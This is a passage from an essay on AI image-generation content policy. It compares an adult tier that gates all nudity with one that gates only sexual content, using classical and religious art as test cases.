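This also makes an adult tier less attractive to the provider. The worst legal and reputational risks come from images of real people and children, and the company would still have to pay for checks against both. The tier would mostly let it stop refusing drawings, which is a small gain for the company even if it matters a great deal to illustrators.

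### Botticelli behind the gate

Museums object to having their art classed with pornography, a point Vienna's tourist board made jokingly with its OnlyFans account. An adult tier that covers all nudity would give every unclothed figure the label that the provider uses for explicit sex, and users would come to see an image of a Jina as adult content. The label could also make the pictures harder to find, as the "adult" tag did for games on itch.io.

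A provider might argue that labelling a nude Venus as adult content is better than refusing to generate it. That is true for adults who are willing to verify their age, but it is fairer to compare a tier that covers all nudity with one that covers only sexual content, which would leave a non-sexual Venus available to everyone.

| Request | Tier covers all nudity | Tier covers sexual content only |
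|---|---|---|
| Botticelli's Venus, Kali, a Digambara Jina | Adults only | Everyone |
| Lajja Gauri | Adults only | Everyone on the wording, though a classifier would probably flag her |
| *Yab-yum*, or Leda with the swan on top of her | Adults only | Adults only |
| An adult game character, undressed | Adults only | Depends on whether the picture is made to arouse |
| The same character having sex | Adults only | Adults only |
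| A fake nude of a real person | Refused | Refused |

The broad gate is easier to run because software can detect bare skin far more reliably than it can judge purpose. Users can also predict the result. Meta's rules for photographs of art come close to this approach. The narrow gate requires a judgment about sexual purpose in every doubtful case, and classifiers make mistakes about painted bodies.

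With an adult tier, though, those mistakes would do less harm than they do now. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented classifier described at the start wrongly flagged 33 of 60 painted nudes. Under a ban on sexual content, nobody can get those 33. If a flag only moves a picture into the adult tier, verified adults can get all 60 and everyone else can still get 27, whereas restricting all nudity to adults would leave everyone else with none.

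Restricting only explicit sex to adults also puts the age check where its errors matter. If ten minors in a hundred get into a tier that holds explicit sex, the provider has a serious failure. If they get into one that holds only Venuses and bathers, they come to little harm, and demanding passports from 900 adults to prevent it is disproportionate. *Yab-yum* stays in the adult tier under either rule, which will seem wrong to some Buddhists. A provider could exempt it by name, as a museum might hang it in an ordinary gallery with a wall note.

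A setting would work in place of an age check for nudity that isn't sexual. Users could switch it on without proving their age, and parents with a linked account could keep it off, as ChatGPT's parental controls already allow for its sensitive content filter. Some families and believers would object that a child could still make a nude goddess on an unlinked account. Teenagers can already draw such images themselves, but a provider that takes the objection seriously could leave the setting off by default and tie it to the age the user has given. This would stop fewer children than Persona does, but adults wouldn't have to send a photo of their face to see a painting.
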